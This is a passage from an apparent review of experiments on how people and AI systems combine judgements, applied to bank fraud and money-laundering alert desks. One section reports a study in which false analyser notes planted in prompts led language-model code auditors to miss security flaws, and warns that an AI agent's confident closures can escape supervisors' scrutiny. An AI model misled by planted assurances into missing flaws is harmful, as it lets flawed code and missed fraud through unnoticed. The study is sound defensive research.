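However, more false alarms do not always make people perform worse. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports an experiment with 78 professional annotators who marked things in video that had to be hidden for privacy. A third of them worked alone, a third had a "restrained" AI system that made few false suggestions, and a third had a "zealous" one that missed little but made more false suggestions. Those with the zealous system worked faster and found more of these things.

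The likely difference is how long checking takes. An annotator can see at a glance that a suggested mark is wrong and delete it, while an investigator may need an hour of searching to clear a false money-laundering alert. A lower threshold therefore makes more sense for alerts that one phone call can settle than for those that need a full review of a company's accounts.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

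Scoring makes this problem worse at the bottom of the queue. In the example queue, 1.25% of the alerts in the low pile are real, which is close to the lowest rate tested in the experiment. If investigators missed real cases at the same 30% rate, they would miss about three of the ten in that pile even if they read every alert. A bank that pays investigators to read the low pile may therefore find fewer real cases than it expects.

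The laboratory miss rate probably overstates how often people miss rare targets in some kinds of work. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that searchers missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. Investigators can usually reopen an alert, but someone with a deadline and several hundred more to read may have little reason to do so. Mixing some known real cases into the low-scoring alerts would make real cases less rare there and would also measure how many investigators miss.

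### Trusting a model until it makes a mistake

Much of the research on algorithm aversion seems at first to contradict the research on automation bias. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. They chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster after watching the model, the human, both or neither make forecasts. Those who had seen the model perform were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

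Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after seeing advice, which was the same number for everyone. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people.

The two results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly in people who had. People's reliance on a model seems to depend more on what they have seen it do than on any general liking or dislike of algorithms. Logg and colleagues also tested national security professionals, who gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

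Investigators at an alert desk see nearly all of the model's false alarms, because they review the high-scored alerts. They hardly ever see the real cases it scored low, because they investigate few low-scored cases (the selective labels problem). The same investigator could therefore become too doubtful of high scores and too trusting of low ones. A general message to trust the model more would correct the doubt about high scores but make the investigator trust low scores even more.

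People may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on a decision about renewing teachers' contracts. In the first two, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. In the second, they were also more willing to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, and it appeared with both human and algorithmic advice.

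The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may also differ from the public, and one experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

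A bank could have this problem even if its model treated every group alike. An investigator might escalate a case with a risk score of 92 when the customer has a foreign name, but close one with the same score when the customer is a local dentist, after the same amount of reading. The overall rate of agreement with the model would look normal. To detect this, a manager would have to compare how often investigators override the same score for different groups of customers and check whether the files justified the difference.

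### Recent experiments with annotators and cadets

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a much larger experiment on whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures from tables in company reports. They each saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure supposedly from an AI system, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand and planted four types of error that AI systems commonly make. Experts had already established the correct figures.

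Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this requirement made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors than those who viewed it favourably, and attitude predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. The first result is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the requirement at random but could not assign attitudes. Many of the participants came from an earlier survey on AI, and only 39% of those invited from it finished the task, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

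The effect of extra work has a counterpart at banks. Escalating an alert usually takes more writing than closing it, so an investigator who disagrees with a low score has to do more work than one who accepts it. Dropping the paperwork for closed alerts, which Court says American guidance now permits, would save a great deal of time but widen that difference, because it would save time only when an investigator decides that nothing is wrong.

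*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All had attended university and were similar in age. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half the advice was wrong. In the easier trials, participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

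When the AI system was wrong in these easier trials, an estimated 8.3% of cadets' answers followed it, compared with 18.2% of the public's. (Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all trials with either right or wrong advice.) Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the source had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while members of the public changed about 12% in both cases. Neither group treated AI and human advice very differently, much as in the Dutch experiments.

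Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but their data cannot establish this. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were much better at the task itself. In practice rounds with two possible answers, cadets were right 77% of the time. The public were right only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

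Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks unreliable, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI advice matched the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. If matching trials were included, a cadet who kept a correct first answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Since half the advice was correct and people seldom changed their answers, this would produce a figure near 45% in almost any group.

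The experiment could not measure errors of omission either, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. For a bank, its most useful finding is probably that only some people adjust to information about a source's testing. The cadets had skill and training that could help them use this information, while the public, on average, could barely do the task.

### When the investigator is a model

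Some banks now use AI agents to investigate alerts, so the reader of a risk score may be a model. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied a similar situation in computer security. They asked large language models to decide whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, and gave them notes from a *static analyser*, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers planted two kinds of false note: false assurances that the code contained a safety check, and false alarms that a check was missing. The code itself contained enough information to disprove either kind.

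Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Its accuracy on code without the flaw rose from 67% to 79% when it received false alarms, because they made it look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found.

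The models could often identify false assurances when asked to check for them. In ordinary audits, the DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It therefore missed false assurances mainly because it did not check them, which resembles Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation for people. The comparison is imperfect because proving that a check is absent may be harder than finding one that is present.

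Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of code. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the model which ones had failed, worked better. It raised accuracy from 54% to 66% in a test that Liu and Gao had planned in advance, though a second model gained only half as much, and that gain could also have been chance. With separate checking, however, the DeepSeek model wrongly rejected 45% of the true warnings.

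On an alert desk, the equivalent of a false assurance is a low score on a real case, or a line in the file wrongly saying that someone has verified the source of the money. An AI agent that closes alerts could miss such mistakes. Its supervisors may catch few of them, because a closed alert with a confident explanation gives them the same reason to stop looking. Banks would do well to check reassuring statements in the file before the agent, or anyone else, relies on them.

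The evidence is limited because Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, studied only short pieces of code in two programming languages, and ran nine of the 11 configurations with extended reasoning switched off. One model disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. It is still unknown whether agents that can look up further records behave in the same way.

### Students, crowd workers and experts

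Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias because their participants have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews research on people who analyse data with help from AI, and reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The studies with the clearest bias mostly asked crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, to judge matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Others gave experts a task that was not part of their job. The bias was weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks like their own.

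Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies in their list, but they name one twice, so there are only eight. They then sort the studies by participants and task into groups of five, two and three, which makes ten, including two that are not in the original list. They also cite one study as evidence of automation bias in this passage and as evidence against it in their introduction.

The pattern holds despite these mistakes. All seven studies of people doing unfamiliar tasks, or tasks in which they had no stake, found automation bias. Of the seven studies of experts doing realistic tasks from their own field, three found a weaker form and four found none. But the studies differed in many other ways, including how hard the task was and how the advice appeared on screen. Studies of experts also tend to be small, so they can easily miss a modest effect. The survey gives reason to expect less automation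 bias among investigators than among crowd workers, but it cannot show how much less.

Incentives explain part of the difference. A crowd worker who earns a fixed sum per task does best by finishing quickly, and accepting the suggested answer is usually quickest. A student who takes part for course credit gets the credit however carefully they work. Investigators may lose their jobs over a bad decision, and many care about catching criminals. But an investigator with a target of 40 alerts a day also has an incentive to finish quickly.

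Other features of the laboratory probably make automation bias look smaller than it is in the workplace. An experiment usually lasts an hour or two, while investigators may see the same model give good advice for months before it fails on a case that matters. Participants also expect a trick and watch for it. No manager will ask them why they closed an alert scored 92, so the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe is unlikely to affect their decisions.

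The tasks also differ from an investigator's. Skitka's students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, and the annotators had the whole table in front of them. An investigator has to decide which records to request and when to stop, and there may be no record that settles the matter. Many of the participants still missed mistakes in the advice, even though being able to check it easily should make mistakes easier to catch.

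## Experiments that change what people are shown, and when

A bank can try to improve how its investigators use a risk score by showing them more, such as the model's reasons, a warning or a measure of its confidence. It can also withhold the score until investigators have formed their own view. Most such changes alter how often people follow the model, but they improve judgement only if people get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If people follow both more often, or both less often, only their trust in the model has changed.

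In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, a person and an AI system disagreed at first in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. At the switching rates given earlier (34% when the AI was right, 20% when it was wrong), people ended up right in 17 or 18 of the 34. They would have been right in 13 if they had always kept their own answer, and in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's.

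These people would have gained from any increase in trust, even a blind one, but investigators at an alert desk might not. In the example queue, four out of five alerts with high scores are false, so if investigators trusted every score more, most of the additional customers they escalated would be honest. A better sense of which outputs are wrong helps everywhere, but more trust helps only where the model is right in most disagreements.

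### A score with nothing added

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested what a bare prediction adds to professional judgement. They gave radiologists past chest X-rays and asked how likely it was that each patient had various conditions. The radiologists also saw an AI system's predictions for some cases, and for some they saw contextual information that the AI system did not have, such as the patient's clinical history. The researchers varied the two separately to measure the effect of each.

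The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists could use extra information, but they had trouble using a conclusion drawn for them from an image they had already looked at.

To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They used the AI's predictions, and the radiologists' conclusions with and without them, to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave the predictions and whether they allowed for the overlap with their own reading. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* calls *automation neglect*. They also double counted information by treating the predictions as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

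The two errors need not cancel out in a given case. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia and sees that the AI's prediction matches may become too confident, because both judgments are based on the same shadow. If the AI's prediction differs because the AI detected something the radiologist missed, the radiologist may give that prediction too little weight.

The average also combines gains and losses. In the 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues report that confident predictions from the AI helped and uncertain ones did harm. A review band consists of the cases where the model is uncertain, so if investigators react as the radiologists did, a bank that shows scores within the band will get the harm without the gains. Theory already suggested that hiding these scores would do little harm, and the radiology experiment suggests that it could even help.

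Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should go either to a person or to the AI, and only rarely to a person assisted by AI. A review band could work this way if investigators decided its cases without seeing the score.

The radiologists might have learned to use the system better with more time. They were reading old cases, with no patient to treat, and had little chance to discover which of its predictions tended to be wrong. Of the 136 whose experience was recorded, 63 had never used such a tool.

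### Showing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make better use of a model's predictions when they can see how it produces them. In four experiments, about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model. Some saw only the facts about each apartment and the model's prediction. Others also saw the formula, with the amount it added for each bathroom or square foot. The model used either two facts or eight.

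People who saw the formula with two facts were best at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have helped. They were also worse at catching its large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. People who could see exactly how the bathrooms had raised the price corrected the error less than people who could not.

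The researchers think the formula gave people too much to take in, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. People did better when a message pointed out the unusual feature. For an alert desk, this suggests that a note such as "this customer is unlike those the model learned from" may be more useful than an account of how the model works, because the note is specific to the output, while the account is the same whether the output is right or wrong.

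Other explanations do concern the particular case. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law school entrance test. They had help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Some saw only its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that supported the answer. In some versions, the explanation also included the case for the AI's second choice, either always or only when the AI was unsure. Human experts wrote some of the explanations.

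People did better with the AI's help than either they or the AI did alone, but the explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Even good explanations written by humans did not solve this problem, perhaps because almost any review contains a few words that support the wrong answer. An investigator faces the same difficulty with a list of suspicious features, since most honest customers have done something that looks suspicious.

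Berger and colleagues expected explanations to make people better at telling right advice from wrong and more willing to take it. They looked for both patterns in a larger pool of data, which includes the reviews from Bansal's experiment and covers 50,390 decisions about reviews and skin cancer, made with 16 versions of explained advice. Neither pattern appeared consistently. Dermatologists who received explanations with the AI's diagnoses were no more accurate than those who received the diagnoses alone.

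### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain from checking it. If reading the explanation is nearly as much work as doing the task, they skip it and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce blind agreement when the task is hard and it makes mistakes easy to see.

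They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves and had little use for an explanation. In a hard maze, tracing the route by eye took effort, but an explanation that drew the AI's path made it easy to see whether the path went through a wall. Explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers in the hard maze, but the benefit shrank when the explanation was harder to read. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right.

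This fits the experiments in which explanations failed, because those explanations didn't let people check the model's answer. People can't confirm an apartment's price by reading the formula a model used to predict it, and highlighted words in a review don't establish what the reviewer thought. But people can easily see that a path through a maze is wrong if it crosses a wall.

Investigators can check only some of the reasons given for an alert. They can check "The receiving company was registered three days ago" in a public record in about a minute, but "Transaction pattern contributed 31% of the score" gives them nothing to look up. Feature attributions often resemble the second example, which may limit how useful SHAP and LIME are to fraud analysts. Even checkable reasons help only with mistakes about facts, since confirming that a company is three days old doesn't show whether its owner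 is honest.

Some explanations describe a model's overall faults instead. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart showing how strongly an AI system's recommendations were biased against an ethnic group and which facts contributed to the bias. Forty-eight people with no legal training decided whether to grant parole to fictional prisoners. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and the chart.

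People agreed with 58.9% of the AI's recommendations without the chart and 56.6% with it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.305), and the data are compatible with anything from agreement rising by about 2 percentage points to falling by nearly 7. Accuracy stayed close to 60% throughout, and people found the version with the chart harder to use.

The experiment could not have shown people getting better at spotting wrong advice. The researchers made the recommendations right exactly half the time and generated the charts with random numbers, so the charts gave no clue about which recommendations were wrong. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Compared with that baseline, people gave the AI's advice only a little weight, with or without the chart.

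Daish and colleagues also report that the chart made decisions fairer, but differences in the number of cases seem to explain this. They measured unfairness as the gap between a person's accuracy on one group and on another, ignoring its direction. With few cases, luck alone produces large gaps. Someone who is right 60% of the time on both groups would still show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported gaps between ethnic groups were 27, 17 and 11 points. The researchers had concluded from an earlier simulation that the different numbers of cases would not matter, but these figures suggest that they did.

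### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

A warning takes much less work to add than an explanation. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of warning on 93 people, nearly all of them students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had to choose the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings, with two applicants rated too high and one too low. People could find the errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

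A third of the participants received only basic instructions. Another third also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The rest read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to justify it afterwards.

| Average per person | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
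|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Right applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The error warning made people look at more pages. They thought they had chosen better applicants, but their choices were not significantly better. The responsibility notice had no clear effect on checking or on choices, much as in the earlier flight simulator experiment where pilots were told they would be accountable.

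More pages may not have meant more careful reading. For the first job, people who had read the error warning spent about two minutes on the applicants' main profiles, while those with basic instructions spent nearly four. The paper does not discuss this difference, and one of the figures could be a misprint. If the difference is real, the warning partly shifted attention from one part of the file to another.

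The warning had little room to improve choices, because people with basic instructions already picked more than four of the five right applicants on average. A harder task might have shown a benefit. People who checked more chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The warning increased checking but did not lead to better choices. A bank that counts the records its investigators open could easily mistake more checking for better work.

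The warning also didn't indicate where the errors were, so it gave people equal reason to doubt every rating, including the correct ones. *Check the box!* suggests planting errors in the system and pointing them out when people miss them. This might work better, because people would learn what a wrong rating looks like. In a real alert queue, a bank would need to ensure that no planted error led to action against a customer.

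### Confidence tied to cost

Unlike a general warning, a display of the model's confidence can show people which predictions to doubt, if confidence is lower where the model is more likely to be wrong. People still need to know how to act on that number. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display for computer-security analysts that connects confidence to the consequences of mistakes.

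The display would show a corrected probability that the alert is an attack, a label for the model's uncertainty, and a recommendation. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, escalation is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 9%. An analyst who sees 30% might close the alert because it is probably not an attack, even though 30% is well above that threshold.

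Nobody has yet tested the display on people. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated its use on a standard set of network traffic, with fixed rules in place of analysts. They assumed that analysts would escalate when the model's probability reached 50% with a plain display, and 70% with a display of uncorrected confidence. With their own display, they assumed that analysts would follow its recommendation and escalate at 9%. They have planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners.

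In the simulation, the proposed display reduced missed attacks from 23,693 to 2,286 with one model and from 27,400 to 77 with another. These gains came almost entirely from lowering the escalation threshold from 50% to 9%, which a security team could do in software without showing analysts anything. The display's safety rule, which escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, never made a difference because the 9% threshold already escalates them.

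The assumed harm from uncorrected confidence is less consistent than it appears in the paper's summary. The 70% rule raised the total cost of errors by about a third with the first model but lowered it slightly with the second. False alarms under the proposed display rose by about 57% with the first model and 50% with the second. The simulation assigns the same cost to each false alarm however long the queue becomes, but a tired analyst might start closing alerts unread.

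The idea is still sensible, because an investigator who doesn't know that the bank considers a 9% probability worth escalating cannot use even a perfect probability well. But knowing this changes the probability at which investigators escalate an alert; it does not help them tell which of two alerts scored at 30% is the real attack.

### Making people decide first

Changing when people see the advice could keep it from steering their search. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of *cognitive forcing*, their term for making people think before accepting an AI system's answer. In one, people decided for themselves before seeing the answer and could then revise their decision. In another, they had to wait for the answer, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

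In the experiment, 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. The simulated AI sometimes recommended the wrong ingredient. People in the forcing versions accepted its wrong answers less often than people who saw an answer and an explanation straight away.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and found them more demanding. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a bank let its investigators choose their own screen, they would probably not choose the design that helps most, and those who need it most might switch it off first.

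Deciding first also leaves a record of what the investigator at an alert desk thought before seeing the score, so the bank can measure how often the score corrects mistakes and how often it causes them. It may also protect the investigator from blame. In the mock trials described earlier, jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

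People can become attached to their first answer, as many did in Berger and colleagues' data even when the AI was right. An investigator may have spent an hour reaching a first view and written a note on it, which could make it even harder to abandon. Making people decide first therefore suits a desk where they follow the model too readily, but it could make matters worse where investigators already ignore a good model.

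### Keeping the two judgements apart

A more radical solution is to stop asking people to judge the advice. In the procedure described earlier, which Berger and colleagues call a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement.

Suppose the first person is right in 75% of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows how these cases turn out under the ordinary arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's advice, and under the tree. It uses the average rates from the ten datasets, including the same switching rates for advised people. Second readers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

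| Separate first judgements | Cases | Finally right, person advised by AI | Finally right, second person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 150 | 120 | 71 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 200 | 68 | 142 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 788 | 813 |

The advised person does worse than the AI alone, which would get 800 right. The tree does slightly better than the AI but needs 350 second readings, or about 14 for each right answer it adds over giving advice. If second readers were right 75% of the time regardless of the AI's answer, the tree would get about 863 right. People make some of the same mistakes as the AI, which removes much of this potential gain.

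The tree beat AI advice by an average of 8 percentage points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third. The gain also depended on the second reader. With a highly accurate one, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, but with a poor one it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. A bank that already escalates difficult alerts to senior staff has the right people as second readers, provided they don't see the score or the first investigator's notes.

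The tree was also more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 versions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, they were right only 51% of the time, so a second person's answer was little better than chance. The tree depends on people who can do the task by themselves, and that skill may fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after three months of using it.

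In the example queue, the model finds 40 of the 50 real cases and unaided investigators find 42, each with 160 false escalations. If the model and both readers made unrelated errors, the tree would find about 46 real cases with about 72 false escalations, and would need roughly 280 second readings. Shared errors would reduce both gains, perhaps by a lot.

The larger drawback is that the first investigator has to read all 1,000 alerts without a score. The bank could no longer save time by letting investigators hurry through the low-scoring alerts, and saving that time is often why a bank buys a model. The tree therefore makes more sense within a review band, where the bank has already decided that a person should look at every case.

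Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure. They took decisions that people had already made alone, paired them in every possible way, and calculated what the tree would have decided. In live use, the second reader would know that the first investigator and the model had disagreed, which might change how they read the file. The first investigator might take less care, knowing that a disagreement would go to someone else. Several of the tasks also had about as many real cases as false ones, and overall accuracy is a poor measure when only 5% of alerts are real. More encouragingly, in all ten datasets the tree caught a larger share of the real cases than advised people did, though it was better at clearing the false ones in only five.

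### Combinations against the better party

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyses 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

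This average includes many combinations that beat both people alone and the AI alone. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but when the AI alone was better, adding people made the result worse by 0.54. People who are better at a task may also be better at recognising a wrong answer to it, which would explain both results.

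Combinations also did worse than the better party alone in tasks that involved a decision, such as classifying an image or making a forecast. They did slightly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but that difference could be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Investigating an alert is mostly a decision task, although gathering evidence and writing the report are more like creative work.

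Explanations and displays of confidence made no detectable difference to how well people and models performed together. The experiments that added them varied greatly in task and design, so a benefit limited to cases where checking the model's output takes little effort could easily disappear in the average.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to combinations, because choosing the better party after seeing the results favours whichever one was lucky in that experiment. Two equally skilled parties will rarely get identical scores, and the combination has to beat the higher one. This probably makes the average shortfall look larger than it is, but it does not explain why combinations did so much better when people were the stronger party.

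Berger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it was still largely unknown which combinations of people and models outperform both, and when. For a bank, the most useful clue is probably whether its investigators or its model currently perform better. Investigators who find 42 of the 50 real cases unaided are slightly ahead of a model that finds 40, and when people were ahead, adding a model helped on average. If the bank installs a model that finds 46, the same investigators with the same screen fall behind it, and in that situation adding people made results worse on average.

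## Experiments with professional analysts on real alerts

An experiment on real alert work needs professional analysts, and a company may employ only a handful of them. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), an early test, kept the analyst's task but used harmless data and replaced the analysts with 159 participants, mostly students who knew some machine learning. They judged whether a model had been right to flag the cases they saw.

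In one experiment, 102 students judged ten cases in which a model had flagged someone it predicted would earn more than $50,000 a year. They judged each case twice, first with the facts and the model's confidence, then also with a SHAP list of the inputs behind the prediction. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference could be due to chance, and a further test ruled out a change of more than five points in either direction. But the students may have stuck to their first answers, which would hide some of any benefit from SHAP.

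Another experiment avoided this problem by showing each person each case only once. Fifty-seven people judged predictions about Portuguese pupils' mathematics results, and SHAP again made no significant difference. But the estimate was very imprecise, and when the explanation neither matched nor contradicted people's intuition, SHAP could have halved the odds of a right answer or more than doubled them. The evidence that SHAP does little therefore comes almost entirely from the experiment on incomes.

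The students also explained how they had decided. Apart from the facts of the case, they mentioned the model's confidence most often. When the SHAP list seemed odd, they typically adjusted the confidence figure up or down in their heads and kept using it. Weerts and colleagues find this worrying, because a model's raw confidence often differs from how often it is right.

The SHAP lists changed what people looked at. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people with a list mentioned the number of absences, compared with two of the 20 without one. As with the error warning in *Check the box!*, people considered more of the file but did not reach better verdicts.

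### The same three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two later experiments used professionals and real orders from a large online retailer. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three fraud analysts. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, tested the same three analysts on orders they had not seen before. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

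The analysts first saw only the facts of each order, such as the addresses, the items and the history of the card. Next they also saw the model's score. Finally, they saw the score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six inputs, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. The middle step separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an earlier test with five anaesthetists lacked this step, so it could not show what the explanations added.

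| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15% |
| Orders per version | 200 (300 with explanations) | 500 |
| Choices | Approve or reject | Approve, reject or escalate |
| **Accuracy** | | |
| Facts only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| With score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| With score and explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% |
| **Fraudulent orders caught** | | |
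| Facts only | 36% | 49% |
| With score | 25% | 49% |
| With score and explanation | 26% to 31% | 38% to 41% |
| **Honest orders rejected** | | |
| Facts only | 16% | 19% |
| With score | 20% | 12% |
| With score and explanation | 10% to 13% | 8% to 12% |
| **Seconds per order** | | |
| Facts only | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| With score | 44.6 | 51.3 |
| With score and explanation | 43.0 to 50.3 | 57.7 to 67.3 |

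The score made the analysts faster in both experiments. It appeared to make them much less accurate in 2021 but made them more accurate in 2022.

The fall in accuracy in 2021 is weaker evidence than it looks. Jesus and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08, which counts as significant only because they set their threshold at 0.10. The orders reviewed with the score also seem to have included more fraud. The published rates fit 92 frauds among 200 orders in the stage without the score and 104 among 196 in the stage with it. The analysts were far better at clearing honest orders than at catching fraud, so a group with more fraud would lower their accuracy whatever they saw on screen. If both groups had been exactly half fraudulent, accuracy would have been about 60% without the score and 53% with it. With so few orders, a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

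Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but that gain was not statistically significant either. There is also little reason to believe the finding that the score made analysts disagree more with each other. Pairs of analysts gave the same verdict 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it, but these percentages are consistent with as few as ten shared orders, and Jesus and colleagues themselves suspect that the shared set was too small.

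### Why approving every order would score 85%

When 15% of orders are fraudulent, approving every order without review is correct about 85% of the time. The analysts in 2022 never reached that accuracy, even with the score, so by accuracy alone the retailer would do better without them.

The accuracy figures also count every escalated order as correct, because Amarasinghe and colleagues assume that a senior analyst always gets it right. The published rates imply that this added 29 correct answers to the stage without the score and 11 to the stage with it. Among the orders the analysts decided themselves, accuracy was about 75% without the score and 82% with it, so the counting rule made the score look slightly less helpful than it was.

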